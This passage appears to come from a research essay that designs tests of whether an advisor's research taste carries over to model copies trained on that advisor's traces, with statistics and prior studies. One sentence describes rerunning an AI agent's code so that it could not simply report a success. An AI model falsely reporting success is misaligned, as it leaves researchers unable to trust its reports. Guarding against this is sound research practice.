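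Some of the 4 shared points may come from practice with the task's format. To measure this, researchers could train another copy on A's traces after shuffling his verdicts and reasons among the plans. That copy would see the same plans and style of comment, but would learn nothing about which plans A prefers. If it scored 61%, only 3 of the 4 points would be due to shared standards.

The 8 points could also be misleading, because A may simply have left clearer notes. The second column of the table helps to rule this out. Write $M_{XY}$ for the share of advisor $Y$'s choices that the copy trained on advisor $X$ predicts. The average advantage of learning from the right advisor is

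$$T = \frac{(M_{AA} - M_{BA}) + (M_{BB} - M_{AB})}{2}$$

In the table, $T$ is (8 + 6) / 2, or 7 points. Suppose instead that the copy trained on A had scored 72% on A and 70% on B, and the copy trained on B had scored 64% and 62%. The copy trained on A would still be 8 points better at predicting A, but it would also be 8 points better at predicting B, so $T$ would be zero. A's notes would have been better training material, but they wouldn't have passed on anything distinctive about A's taste.

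Only the pairs on which the advisors disagree contribute to $T$, because when they agree, a copy matches both or neither. If A and B disagree on 30% of pairs, a $T$ of 7 points means that the copies match their own advisor in about 62% of the disagreements.

The advisors should also judge some pairs twice, several weeks apart. Suppose A repeats his choice 82% of the time, and each choice has the same independent chance of matching his lasting preference. That chance is then 90%, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. No copy could be expected to predict more than 90% of his choices, so a score of 72% should be compared with 90% rather than 100%.

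### Early versions of this test

Researchers have already tried parts of this design on simpler judgments. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. A language model then read a few of one annotator's past judgments and predicted new ones, choosing between the first reply, the second and neither. It was right 51.5% of the time on helpfulness and 47.7% on harmlessness, compared with 47.1% and 45.0% when the examples came from other annotators.

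When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the model predicted the annotator's answer 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. This is weak evidence that the model picked up something personal to the annotator. Overall, the model did not do significantly better than always giving the annotator's most common answer. Having advisors choose between two plans, shown in random order, would make that strategy no better than guessing.

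Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) came closer to research ideas in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*. Experts scored about 300 product ideas based on patents, and models predicted each expert's scores from examples scored by that expert or by other experts. The researchers then measured the overlap between the half of the ideas that the model rated highest and the half that the expert rated highest. Using the same expert's examples instead of other experts' raised the overlap from 49% to 67% for market size and from 46% to 62% for technical validity. For innovativeness, which is closer to research taste, it lowered the overlap from 68% to 56%.

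These studies put examples in a prompt. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model for each of nine experts, using the scores that expert had given to business proposals. For one expert, the share of scores that the model predicted exactly rose from 2% to 29%. Much of that increase could come from learning which scores the expert tends to give, which is another reason to use forced choices.

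It is unclear whether the traces should include reasons. In the business study, adding the experts' stated criteria made one method, which edits a model's parameters directly, less accurate for seven of the nine. But in the chatbot study, adding annotators' explanations of particular judgments improved accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points. A test with advisors should therefore train some copies on verdicts alone and others on verdicts with reasons.

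### Ruling out topics

If A works on school meals and B on teacher training, a copy could side with A by always choosing the plan about food. Hirota and colleagues guarded against a narrow version of this by taking their examples and the test idea from different patents. In a test with research advisors, both plans in a pair should be about the same topic, such as school breakfasts, so that a preference for school meals can't help the copy choose between them.

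The copy could still learn that A likes a certain method, such as comparing schools just above and below a cutoff. That preference may be part of A's taste, or it may be a habit he follows even when the method is unsuitable. The test should include plans in which his favourite method would fail, for example because only six schools are close to the cutoff. If A rejects those plans and the copy approves them, the copy has learned his preference for the method but not his judgment about when to use it.

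Some of the pairs should also come from topics that appear in neither advisor's traces. These pairs matter most for showing transmission. Researchers could compare the copies' results on them with those of a simple program given only the topics and methods each advisor usually prefers.

### How many pairs

The 95% margin of error for a score $p$ on $n$ pairs is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

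A score of 60% on 92 pairs, as in the test by Baig and colleagues, has a margin of 10 points either way. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, or about 370.

The same number of pairs would be about right for the test with two advisors. If A and B disagree on 30% of 370 pairs, they disagree on 111. If a copy's true rate of siding with its own advisor is 62%, those 111 pairs give about an 80% chance of detecting that it does better than a coin toss. With 92 pairs, there would be only about 28 disagreements, and the test would probably miss the effect.

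An effect of this size is plausible. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) describes models that predict one person's preferences between images that people in general rate equally. The models were right 57% of the time for faces, 56% to 66% for photographs and 62% for artworks. Preferences about research may be easier or harder to predict.

At five minutes a pair, 370 pairs would take each advisor about 31 hours. To save time, the advisors could give quick verdicts on many pairs and then study only those on which they disagreed, though the final figures would have to come from the careful verdicts. The test would also need more than two advisors, because even a very precise result for A and B might reflect something unusual about those two people. Using eight or ten advisors would be better than asking two for thousands of verdicts.

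### Carrying out the projects

A copy that predicts A perfectly will also repeat his mistakes, so researchers would test in a second stage whether his preferences lead to good research.

Each copy, the original model and each advisor would choose ten projects from the same pool of 60 plans, and a computer would pick ten more at random. One team would carry out all the chosen projects with the same budget for each, and judges would assess the finished work. Neither the team nor the judges would know who had chosen which projects. If the team carried out only the projects that A's copy chose, nobody would find out whether the copy had rejected better ones.

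In Kanke's study of small machine-learning experiments, an AI agent attempted every experiment, including those that the proposing model had ranked last. The agent saw one plan at a time and wasn't told its rank or which model had proposed it. Kanke then deleted the agent's results and reran its code on a different machine, so the agent couldn't simply report a success. The AI models that assessed the work weren't told who had proposed or carried out each experiment.

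Larger projects would take far more work. At 103 hours per project, the average in the study by Si and colleagues, 40 projects would take about 4,100 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. If project scores have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the average scores of two sets of 20 projects would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the test would detect only a large difference in taste. The copies would also choose some of the same projects, and those projects couldn't be used to tell which copy chose better.

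For this reason, the first experiments should probably use small machine-learning projects that AI agents can finish in hours. These experiments would test only the part of an advisor's taste that applies to quick projects. Experiments in fields such as education or medicine would need human teams and take years.

### Giving students the same test

Doctoral students could take this test too. Suppose A's students side with him in 54% of his disagreements with B when they arrive, and in 62% three years later, when tested on new pairs. His teaching can't explain the first 4 points above chance, which probably reflect which students chose him. It may explain the other 8, especially if B's students move towards B over the same period.

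Each laboratory takes only a few students a year, and students in the same laboratory influence one another, so the study would need many laboratories. Some doctoral programmes have new students spend a few months in each of several laboratories. Researchers could randomize the order and test the students after each stay. This would remove the selection effect, although a few months may be too short to learn much taste.

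MATS, a fellowship that places people with mentors in AI safety research, has used a test of research taste to help select fellows. Applicants assessed an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants for summer 2026 with whether any mentor ranked them as someone to work with. These figures are provisional because the analysis is unsigned and isn't on MATS's main website, which confirms that applicants take a research-taste assessment but doesn't give the figures.

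When an applicant whom a mentor had ranked was compared with one whom no mentor had ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher taste score 63% of the time (95% interval 57% to 69%). Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the test's top category and 12% of those in the bottom one. A general score for research, technical and personal skills predicted the rankings about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so they seem to measure different things. Using both raised the figure to 67%, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, but the interval for the improvement just includes zero.

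The test may also have influenced the rankings it was supposed to predict. According to the analysis, mentors disregarded the high scores of applicants who had misused AI on the test, which implies that they could see the results. A ranking is also only a mentor's guess about how well someone will do. MATS (2026) reports that in three earlier groups of fellows, a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated their work. This is partly to be expected, because most of the people who got in had done well on the coding test, so their scores varied less. As of May 2026, mentors had not yet evaluated the fellows who took the taste test.

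MATS could fairly easily turn this into a test of whether taste has been passed on. Mentors would answer the same questions as the applicants, and fellows would answer a new set at the end of the programme. MATS could then see whether fellows' judgments had moved closer to their own mentor's than to those of the other mentors.

### Results that would count against each view

People who think taste passes only through shared practice expect a copy trained on A's written traces to miss most of what his students learn. The copy would be evidence against this view if it agreed with A on unfamiliar topics as often as his graduating students do, and chose projects that turned out as well as the students' projects. If the copy failed, people who hold this view would still have to show that lack of contact with A was the reason. A second copy would support their case if it did better after A had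 criticised its proposals.

To test whether a field's record is enough to teach taste, researchers would train another copy of the model on the field's papers, citations and journals. If that copy's projects turned out no better than the original model's, but the projects chosen by the copies trained on advisors' traces did turn out better, then the traces would contain useful judgment that the record lacks, or at least that the model couldn't extract from the record.

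Another copy could learn from the results of thousands of short experiments, with no advisor. If results are all a learner needs, adding A's traces should make little difference to how well its projects turn out, and a large improvement would count against that view. It would also count against that view if the copy became excellent at choosing hour-long experiments but no better than the original model at choosing year-long projects, unless enough results from year-long projects could improve those choices too.

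Sceptics expect $T$ to be close to zero once the two plans in each pair share a topic. If it isn't, they expect the copies to have learned preferences that don't lead to better research. They would be wrong if the copies reliably sided with their own advisors and chose better projects than the original model did, even if A's copy and B's copy chose different projects. The advisors' disagreement would then reflect two kinds of good taste, and a student could benefit from learning either.
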